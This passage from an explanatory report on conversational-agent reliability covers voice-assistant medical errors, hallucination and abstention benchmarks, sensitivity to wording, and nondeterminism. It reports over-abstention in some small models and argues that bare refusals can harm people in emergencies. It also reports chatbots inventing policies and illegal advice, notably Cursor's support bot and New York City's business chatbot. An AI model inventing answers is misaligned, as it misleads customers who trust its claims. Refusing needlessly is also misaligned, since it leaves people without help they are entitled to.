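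Miner's team read out fixed sentences and did not study what users would do next. For *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people use Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a laboratory. With each assistant, participants worked through two scenarios about medication and one emergency. They asked for advice in their own words for up to five minutes and then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

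In 394 tasks, participants settled on an action 168 times. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have been fatal. The assistants differed greatly, as these counts, worked out from the published figures, show:

| Assistant | Tasks | No action reported | Harmless action | Potentially harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 9 | 2 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 37 | 20 |
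| Siri | 129 | 29 | 73 | 27 |

Few participants using Alexa chose a potentially harmful action, because few reached any decision. Among those who reached one, 27 per cent of Siri's users and 35 per cent of Google Assistant's chose something potentially harmful. Only 11 of Alexa's users reached a decision, too few to compare, and 2 of them made a potentially harmful choice. Participants trusted Siri most, with a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, and Alexa least, with a median of 1.

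One participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for chronic back pain and were going out that night, and asked how many drinks would be all right. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. with a label mentioning the back pain. The unforeseen request had triggered a procedure meant for something else, but the participant took the alarm as an answer and concluded that drinking was safe until ten.

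Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote scenarios beyond the assistants' abilities and assumed the worst case in their ratings, so the harm rates do not describe everyday use. They also attributed 20 of the 44 harmful cases they analysed to the user alone, often because the user left out an allergy or another drug and got a correct answer to an incomplete question. A later audit, *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts*, still found gaps in coverage. It judged 104 of 240 replies appropriate, and none of the assistants it tested replied appropriately to "My partner attacked me".

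### Agents that answer anyway

A language-model agent is not limited to a fixed list of requests. It would probably handle the message about the greeting better than any of the older systems, with condolences, instructions for ending the contract and some attention to the recording. But if neither the system prompt nor the company's documents mention saved greetings, the model can still generate convincing steps for saving one, including a form that does not exist.

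Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing encourage models to guess when they are unsure. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average is p − (1 − p), and guessing is better only when p is above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, as well as add more tests for invented answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test, already scores a wrong answer below an abstention.

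Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by admitting ignorance or asking for a missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rested on false premises, some had no known answer, and others left out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The models did well on questions with no known answer but poorly on most other kinds. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. A carefully worded system prompt increased it, though the researchers doubt that prompts can solve the underlying problem.

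Those models date from 2024, the generation of GPT-4o and o1. A more recent test, *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), uses questions about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Because the names refer to nothing, the researchers count every reply as invented unless the model abstains.

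The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked whether an invented technical term existed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain 2.8 per cent of the time. When asked what the term meant, it failed 35 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B, on its lowest reasoning setting, the rates were 4 and 55 per cent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on nearly 30 per cent of both questions when the name belonged to an invented event, place or creative work. Still, customers tend to ask the riskier kind of question. Someone who has heard of a "bereavement credit" will ask how to claim it rather than whether it exists.

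Some models kept their rates of invention low partly by abstaining too often. Of the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full set, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B invented least, but they also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts. The researchers also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained a false claim about a related subject.

Searching the web or the company's own documents can help. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained correctly, probably because the search found nothing, though they did not measure this. They expect less benefit with rare terms, where a search returns a few loosely related pages, and in settings where privacy prevents a search. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for newer ones may differ.

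Another approach is to train the model to signal when it has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain explicitly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to produce "I don't know" in a fixed format that ordinary software can recognise. A company could use that output to trigger the same fallback that a low classifier score once triggered, such as a transfer to a person. It would still have to measure how often the model gave a wrong answer without the signal.

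### Cursor, New York City and Air Canada

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one asked why, the company's support bot replied by email that a subscription covered only one device. The bot had invented this policy. Other users read about it online, and some announced that they were cancelling before a co-founder explained that an AI support bot had made a mistake. He apologised, and the company began to label the bot's emails as AI-generated. The designers had not foreseen the question because the fault was new, and the invented policy explained the symptoms well enough for people to believe it.

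New York City's chatbot for business owners gave wrong answers to questions its designers should have expected. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services, to answer questions about running a business. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that its answers had included claims that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The city kept it online with stronger warnings. In January 2026, according to The Markup, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down. The questions were within the chatbot's stated purpose, so a filter for out-of-scope messages would not have blocked them.

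Writers often group these two cases with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. This contradicted another page on the site. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages.

The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish what kind of program gave the answer. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month. A language model could have invented the rule, but an employee could equally have written an outdated or careless sentence into a template. Unless the airline discloses how the chatbot worked, the case is evidence that chatbots give false information about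 policies, but not specifically that language models do.

### Refusing or guessing

Many designers hold that it is safer for an agent to refuse openly than to guess fluently, and Bickmore's study gives this some support. Per 100 tasks, Siri led to about 50 more harmless actions than Alexa, but also 19 more potentially harmful ones. Two-thirds of Siri's potentially harmful cases could have been fatal, and few people would accept that risk for a quick answer about medication.

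The study could not show any harm from refusals, because the judges rated only the actions that participants reported. Someone who gave up on Alexa counted as unharmed, even in the scenario where a friend's face swells and she struggles to breathe. In a real emergency like that, five minutes of "Sorry, I don't know that one" could also be fatal. Whether refusing is safer depends on what people do afterwards, which the study did not track. A person with a pharmacist nearby loses little from a refusal, but someone who has finally told a phone about an assault may not try again.

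Instead of answering or refusing, an agent can usually refer the user to help. Siri's rule of referring even people with sore feet to hospitals was crude, but it required no diagnosis and gave the right advice to someone having a heart attack. Cortana did not need to understand much about a rape to give the user a hotline number. For dangerous subjects, a broad rule that refers people to help seems better than a guess or a bare refusal, provided it does not trigger so often that people learn to ignore it.

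The telephone company's agent can do the equivalent by handing the conversation over before it takes any step it cannot reverse. It can tell the customer that it does not know whether the greeting can be saved, leave her mother's account open, and pass the message to a member of staff. The customer then has to wait, and the company has to use an employee's time. If nobody is available to take over, the agent has still refused her request, though more politely.

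## The same request in different words

Even a request that the designers planned for can fail if the customer words it unexpectedly. One customer of the telephone company writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", and the agent should follow the same procedure for both. It should also handle "CANCEL MY SUBSCRIPTION", "cancle my subscripton", and a message with a stray line break.

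### Keyword rules

Suppose a script starts the cancellation procedure whenever a message contains both "cancel" and "subscription". "End my plan" contains neither word, so the rule does not match. The program compares strings of letters, so it does not connect "end" with "cancel" until a designer adds the connection.

Adding synonyms to a rule takes little work. With seven verbs, such as "end" and "terminate", and five nouns, such as "plan" and "contract", the rule covers 35 combinations with 12 words. But the expanded rule also matches "When does my plan end?", which is a question about a date, and it still misses "I'm moving to another company". Each new synonym makes the rule match more rewordings, but also more messages that mean something else.

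One advantage of scripts is that the designer can rule out some failures without running a test. If the program converts each message to lower case and reduces repeated spaces to one before matching, capitals and extra spaces cannot change the result. No such step handles every spelling mistake, although a spelling corrector would catch many.

### Intent classifiers

A trained classifier can recognize a request that doesn't match its examples word for word. If its examples for ending a contract include "cancel my subscription" and "I want to end my contract", it will probably label "end my plan" correctly. It is less reliable on wordings further from its examples.

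In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network that handled requests about weather and alarms. They trained it on 25,000 requests with 11 intents and 7 kinds of slot. It got the intent and every slot right on 87.1 per cent of 7,000 ordinary test requests. Some of its errors looked arbitrary. For example, it handled "What's the high today in Sydney" but not "What's the high in Portland today".

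To find more failures, the researchers automatically reworded the test requests by translating them into Czech or Spanish and back, or by passing them through a network that reproduced sentences with some random noise. They kept only rewordings that changed the classifier's choice of intent. Because rewording can also change a request's meaning ("cancel the alarm" might become "pause the alarm"), people then relabelled a sample of these and threw out the meaningless ones. The classifier scored 29.2 per cent on average on the remaining sentences.

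The researchers had picked sentences on which the classifier's output had already changed, so that figure does not mean that rewording breaks seven requests in ten. It shows that many ordinary requests have a close rewording that breaks them, but it does not estimate how often a customer would write one.

Einolghozati's team then tried two ways of training against the problem. The first added back-translated rewordings to the training data, each with the intent of its original. This raised the score on the hard sentences to 40.3 per cent and lowered the ordinary score slightly, to 86.4. The second, called logit pairing, adds a penalty during training whenever a sentence x and its rewording x′ receive different scores. In simplified form, for the intents, the penalty is

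λ × average over i of (z_i(x) − z_i(x′))²

where z_i is the score for intent i before softmax and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Both methods together reached 41.3 per cent on the hard sentences but only 83.6 on the ordinary ones. Compared with the first method alone, that is one point gained and 2.8 lost, which would be worthwhile only if about three-quarters of all messages were of the hard kind.

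Any new network was likely to do somewhat better, because the researchers had chosen the sentences to defeat one particular network. This effect was probably small, though, since five separately trained copies of that network scored only 31.2 per cent when combined. Training helped most with the kind of rewording it included. Adding Spanish back-translations to the training data nearly doubled the score on test sentences made the same way, from 21.4 to 41.5 per cent, but raised it only from 32.8 to 37.5 per cent on sentences from the noisy network.

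In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) studied variations common in real messages to conversational systems. They used two public datasets, ATIS (questions about air travel) and SNIPS (commands for a voice assistant). Trained staff wrote the synonyms, paraphrases, abbreviations and changes of word form. A program put whole messages into capitals or replaced 15 per cent of the words with misspellings people had made. The classifier was based on BERT, the pretrained network that did well on known requests in the CLINC150 tests.

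The last two columns of this table give the results after the researchers retrained the classifier on a mixture of all the variations.

| Change to the message | Intent accuracy, air travel | Intent accuracy, voice commands | Air travel, retrained | Voice commands, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Synonyms | 76.8% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases | 77.8% | 98.5% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
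| Abbreviations | 85.5% | 97.6% | 89.2% | 98.6% |
| Misspellings | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| All capitals | 72.2% | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

Synonyms and paraphrases each lowered the classifier's score by about 20 points on the travel questions but did not lower it on the voice commands. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the training sentences. In the travel data, "flight" appeared with one intent and "plane" with another, about types of aircraft. When "plane" replaced "flight" in a sentence where the two meant the same, the classifier chose the aircraft intent. The travel data also had 430 different words outside the slot values, compared with 842 in the voice commands, so the classifier was trained on fewer ways of phrasing a request.

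The collapse on messages in capitals is the most striking result in the table and probably the easiest to prevent. BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary that lacks most words in capitals, so it broke "WOULD" into W, O, U and LD. Converting messages to lower case first, as a script can, would presumably have avoided this on the travel data, because the training sentences there were already mostly in lower case.

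Misspellings barely affected intent accuracy, but on the travel questions they lowered the score for slots from about 95 to 86.5 out of 100, because the classifier often failed to recognise values such as "nite". A telephone customer who misspelled a date might therefore reach the right procedure with the wrong date or none.

Retraining recovered most of the losses and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Training on one type of change also gave some benefit on others. For example, training on paraphrases alone raised accuracy on synonyms in the travel data from 76.8 to 91.8 per cent. But accuracy on capitals improved much only when the training data included them.

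### Language models and rigid scoring

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that trivial changes to a prompt could change a language model's test scores. This surprised them because language models learn from far more varied text than any intent classifier, and instruction training presents the same kinds of task in many wordings. Sclar and colleagues reported significant effects from changing capitals, spaces or separators, and Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between rewordings of the same instruction. Many researchers concluded that language models are inherently sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

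Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected the scoring instead. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, ignoring its written reply. If the prompt asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option B", the reply no longer starts with the letter, and this comparison can give the wrong result. Scoring of free answers can be just as crude. A method that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the stored answer is "50 years".

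The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 templates. A template is the text around a question, including the instruction, the labels on the options and the requested form of answer. They scored the replies first by the older methods and then with a language model as judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

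Scoring with the judge greatly reduced the variation on a set of school science questions. Under the old method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a point. On mathematics problems, where the old method already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave nearly equally stable results. For the older Llama 2, the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2, so rigid scoring may well have inflated some of the early findings too.

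But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. For Gemma 2, this happened on 14 per cent of the sampled science questions, although its overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. On graduate-level science questions, it happened for almost half of the sample. The models always picked the top-scoring token, so chance probably explains little of this variation.

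For a conversational agent, the template corresponds roughly to the system prompt, which the company writes. If a company rewrites its prompt, its test score could stay the same even though some customers who used to get right answers now get wrong ones. Hua's team did not reword the questions themselves, which a customer would write.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions as well as the text around them. Their main test put eight models through six multiple-choice benchmarks, with four groups of changes:

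- Word-level changes, such as typing errors, deleted small words like "of", split or merged words, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

Human annotators and a language-model judge checked the riskiest word-level changes, and the judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost information needed for the answer.

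To separate hard questions from sensitivity to wording, the researchers record each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for every question in every wording. They then split the variance of these results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If q_i is the share of question i's wordings that a model answers correctly, the first part is the variance of q_i across questions, and the second is the average of q_i(1 − q_i). The brittleness score is the second part divided by the sum of the two parts.

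On a test of four questions, a model that gets two right in every wording and the other two wrong in every wording has an accuracy of 50 per cent and a brittleness score of 0. A model that gets each question right in half of its wordings has the same accuracy but a brittleness score of 1, because whether it answers correctly depends entirely on the wording.

Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the freely downloadable models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A high share may mean only that a model has few consistent failures left. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model always gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their wordings. Wording then accounts for about 20 per cent of the variance, although it affects only a tenth of the questions. If the model improves and always gets 88 right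 and 2 wrong, with the same 10 still varying, the share rises to 38 per cent.

The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. This table shows the drop in percentage points under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with its minimal reasoning setting.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
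| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

With the original wording, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6 per cent and GPT-5 scored 74.0. Every model in the table lost at least six points to some word-level change. Paraphrases, which are closer to the difference between "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription", barely lowered any model's score except GPT-5's. GPT-5's loss is uncertain because it varied greatly between benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

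Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more robust. In a separate analysis, three word-level changes lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. The altered questions also led to poorer reasoning.

### How far the results conflict

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua's team showed that the choice of template has little effect on average accuracy when the scoring is sensible. Romanou's team found that most models also handle paraphrased questions well. The studies still differ mainly on spelling, spacing and stray characters, which Hua's team did not test.

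Rigid scoring could account for part of the losses in Brittlebench too. Its main results count an answer only if the model places a letter inside a particular tag, so a model that picks the right option but omits the tag gets no credit. The separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out answers that the software could not read. In that analysis, typing errors, deleted small words and extra spaces still lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently, and the paper does not reconcile them.

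The word-level changes are also harsher than most people's typing. The default setting gives each word a 50 per cent chance of a typing error, whereas Sengupta's team misspelled 15 per cent of words. Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss, 6.49 points, came from inserting runs of up to ten spaces at random, even inside words. Hardly anyone types like that, though text copied from a badly formatted document can look similar. Typing errors lowered its score by 4.28 points. In a further test on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typing errors grew, so one or two mistakes in a message should reduce accuracy much less than these figures suggest.

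The paraphrases may instead be easier than customers' real messages, because GPT-4o probably turns an awkward question into clear, standard English. Llama 3.1 8B did two or three points better on GPT-4o's paraphrases than on the originals. Customers leave out the subject, use a local word for a bill or put the request after a long complaint. Romanou and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found consistent losses when people wrote the alternative instructions, though with older models. A good test of current models would use messages from many customers making the same request in their own words, but neither team ran one.

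Romanou's team ran each wording only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. This affects the brittleness scores more than the accuracy losses. A random flip adds to the variance whether the answer becomes right or wrong, so the brittleness score is only an upper limit on the effect of wording. Random flips largely cancel out in accuracy averaged over thousands of questions, although picking the worst of several changes slightly exaggerates the loss.

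Finally, multiple-choice tests leave out some of what happens in a conversation. A customer who sends a garbled message can correct the agent's misunderstanding in the next one, and a well-designed agent can ask what the customer meant. But an agent can also copy the customer's mistakes into its answer, which a model that only picks a letter cannot do. When Romanou's team altered the instructions for short programming tasks, the success rate of Qwen3 32B fell from 37 per cent to 1 per cent. The models often interpreted the task correctly but reproduced the broken spelling in their code, for example by writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program would not run. An agent that copies a misspelled surname into an account search could fail in the same way.

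### Why wording affects a language model

To a person, "cancel" and "cancle" are nearly the same word. A language model receives them as different tokens, and its training has to teach it to treat them alike. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at what happens to such differences inside a model. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, h. For two prompts with the same meaning, they derive an approximate limit on how far the log probability of the correct next token can differ:

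|difference in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in h, and the last term is the distance between the two prompts' representations. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer, and the limit grew. When Liu and Chu forced the two representations to be identical at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

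This account is plausible, but the mathematics supports it only weakly. The difference can be small even when the limit on it is high, and the approximation holds only when the two representations are close, which they are not in the later layers. The experiment that forced the representations together is better evidence. However, the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies usually rent, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in those models.

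### Medical questions

Sensitivity to wording matters most where a wrong answer could injure someone, as in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on questions from a medical exam, replacing terms with synonyms or changing the sentence structure. The abstract warns of models that change diagnoses when someone rewords the question. In one example, rewording changed the answer from the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, to fluid in the lungs.

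In Alkaeed's study, GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell only from 99 per cent to 96 with synonyms and 94 with changed sentences, and the other models showed similar declines. "Valid" may not mean medically correct, however. The study used just 100 questions per condition, and the models were old, including two based on BERT. Some substitutions also seem to change the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used for it). The study is a reason to test medical agents with reworded questions, but its results are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

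### Which rewordings still matter

Today, ordinary rewording mainly causes problems for keyword scripts and for classifiers whose training examples are too alike. A company can reduce these problems by collecting the phrases its customers use and adding them to the rules or the training data. A large language model that handles "cancel my subscription" should rarely fail on "end my plan". GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may be an exception, which matters because companies may choose such a setting to make replies faster and cheaper.

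Stray quotation marks mainly harm the freely downloadable models, including large ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost 22 points from a few quotation marks, so its other scores are almost meaningless for a company whose software adds such characters by accident. Llama 3.1 70B lost 10.5 points from the same quotation marks and 8 from line breaks, though line breaks did less harm to the other models. Developers can fix this by cleaning up the text before the model receives it, at least where the spacing and punctuation carry no meaning.

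Heavy misspelling is harder to remove, and it lowered the accuracy of every model in the main Brittlebench test, including the two commercial ones. Neither Hua's nor Romanou's team tested the newest models, which may do better. If they do not, the extra failures will mostly affect people who make many writing mistakes, such as some customers with dyslexia or those using a second language, and a company that tests its agent only on error-free sentences would not notice.

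## Whether the same request gets the same answer twice

Customers may get different results when they word a request differently, or even when they send exactly the same message. Suppose two people with the same plan and joining date both write to the telephone company, "I want to end my phone contract." If the agent is repeatable, both get the same outcome, such as the same fee for leaving.

### Scripts and sampling

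A script gives the same reply to the same message unless its author wrote variation into it, as Weizenbaum did with ELIZA's rotating replies. ELIZA still gives the same replies in the same order if the user restarts it and types the same messages again. A program that picks its replies at random normally would not. But programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence, so a programmer could still replay the conversation.

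A language-model agent's replies normally vary because it samples each token. In the earlier example, where the next word could be "call", "reply" or "visit", two customers would get the same word about half the time at a temperature of 1, and 77 per cent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the agent no longer samples, so its replies should be identical.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

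In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large downloadable model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

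The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each token comes from a huge number of such sums.

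Rounding would give the same error every time if the order of the calculations never changed. Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel processing on graphics processors does not cause these changes in order for the usual calculations in a language model. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last digit. Engineers had often blamed parallel processing because a graphics processor's many cores may finish in a different order on each run.

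The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The software picks the fastest way to split up the sums for a batch of that size, and the size depends on how busy the server is. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same replies, but each customer controls only one of those requests, so the variation looks random to them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) concludes that fixing the seed removes the randomness of sampling but not the variation caused by batching.

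The rounding differences are tiny, and they change a reply only where two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a very small model's token choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent). All 62 changes happened at steps where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3 per cent of steps were that close.

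Rare changes add up over a long reply because each token depends on the ones before it. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model answer school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of its answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. The same rounding could in principle affect an intent classifier that shares a server, but the classifier makes only one main choice per message, so near ties should seldom affect the result.

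### Making the calculation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add long lists of numbers so that the numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests on a smaller model, though the lab had not put much work into making it fast.

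Other researchers have tried to make answers repeatable with less overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast calculation and checks its tokens against a repeatable one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained their model to widen the gap between its two top scores, which cut the share of differing answers from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. They also found that no tokens changed when the computer stored numbers with more digits, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

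A company that rents its model can make these changes only if the provider offers them. Its own tests can also be misleading. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's models, more than half of the steps showed rounding differences with 256-token texts, but none did with 512-token texts, so anyone who tested only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

### Wording, outcome and path

Counting different texts exaggerates how much an agent's behaviour varies, because differently worded answers, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", can both be correct. For the telephone company, "The fee is $60" differs only in wording from "You would pay $60 to leave", but differs in outcome from "There is no fee". Two conversations can also reach the same outcome with the steps in a different order, for instance if the agent looks up the contract before asking for confirmation in one and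 afterwards in the other.

A model's answer can change between runs even at temperature zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeatedly asked models which side should win in 500 hard legal disputes based on real cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes named different winners for the same dispute. One would expect near ties in hard cases, so answers to routine questions about a contract should vary less.

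Lowering the temperature makes short verdicts more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. However, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the success rates of software-repair agents varied at least as much between runs at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures. A repair takes far more tokens than a verdict, so there are probably many more chances for a near tie between possible next tokens to change what the agent does.

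*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office tasks, running each task ten times per model at a temperature of 1, with simulated tools such as a calendar and an e-mail search. Fewer than 5 per cent of the final messages matched word for word. The sequences of tools the models used were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details the models passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69.

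When a model's tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, it completed the task correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when similarity was lower. Differences in the details had no clear connection with success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the sequence is a warning sign and variation in the details is harmless, but his scoring method partly produces this result. A run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools, so leaving one out made the sequence less similar and also made the result wrong. The scoring checked only the key details, so variation in the others could not make a run count as wrong.

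The steps an agent takes can matter even when they lead to the right result. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that fills orders and sometimes charges the customer's card before checking the stock. Either sequence gives the same result if the agent finishes, but if it is interrupted after charging the card, the customer may have paid for an item the shop doesn't have.

### Counting repeated successes

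An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on a task it has just completed. Two other measures address this by using k independent attempts at the same task. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works. A customer usually gets one attempt and can't test the result. For this reason, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents with simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

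For a task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents with the same success rate can score very differently:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | over 0.999 | 0.43 |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

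Suppose one agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, while another always fails on the same tenth of requests and handles the rest correctly. If each customer makes one request, both agents fail one customer in ten. If eight customers make the same request, the first agent will probably fail at least one of them, whatever the request is. The second will fail either none of them or all eight.

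Nobody knows p exactly, and putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives biased results. With the correction for pass@k from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and its counterpart for pass^k from Yao and colleagues, a task with c successes in n runs has the estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 0.20, whereas 0.9^8 is 0.43. The lower figure may look wrong if p really is 0.9, but other sets of ten runs will contain ten successes and score 1. Over many sets, the corrected estimate averages 0.43, and the simple one averages 0.55.

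### Outcome consistency

An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly repeatable, yet its pass^k is 0. To separate repeatability from success, Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency. For a task with success probability p, it is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is again the average over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if success is a coin toss. The chance that two runs agree is p² + (1 − p)², which equals one half plus half of this score.

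In one of Rabanser's examples, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies the identical request on the other two. If p is 0.6, the outcome consistency score is 0.2², or 0.04, and two customers with the same claim would get opposite decisions 48 per cent of the time. An agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest also averages 60 per cent success, but its outcome consistency is 1.

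Here too, the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. Take the agent with p = 0.6 on every task, and run each task five times, as Rabanser's team does. Two or three successes give a score of 0.04, one or four give 0.36, and none or five give 1. These results have probabilities of 57.6, 33.6 and 8.8 per cent, so the average score is

0.576 × 0.04 + 0.336 × 0.36 + 0.088 × 1 = 0.232

which is almost six times the true value. In general, K runs add 4p(1 − p)/K to the average:

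| Runs per task | Average score when the true value is 0.04 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.050 |

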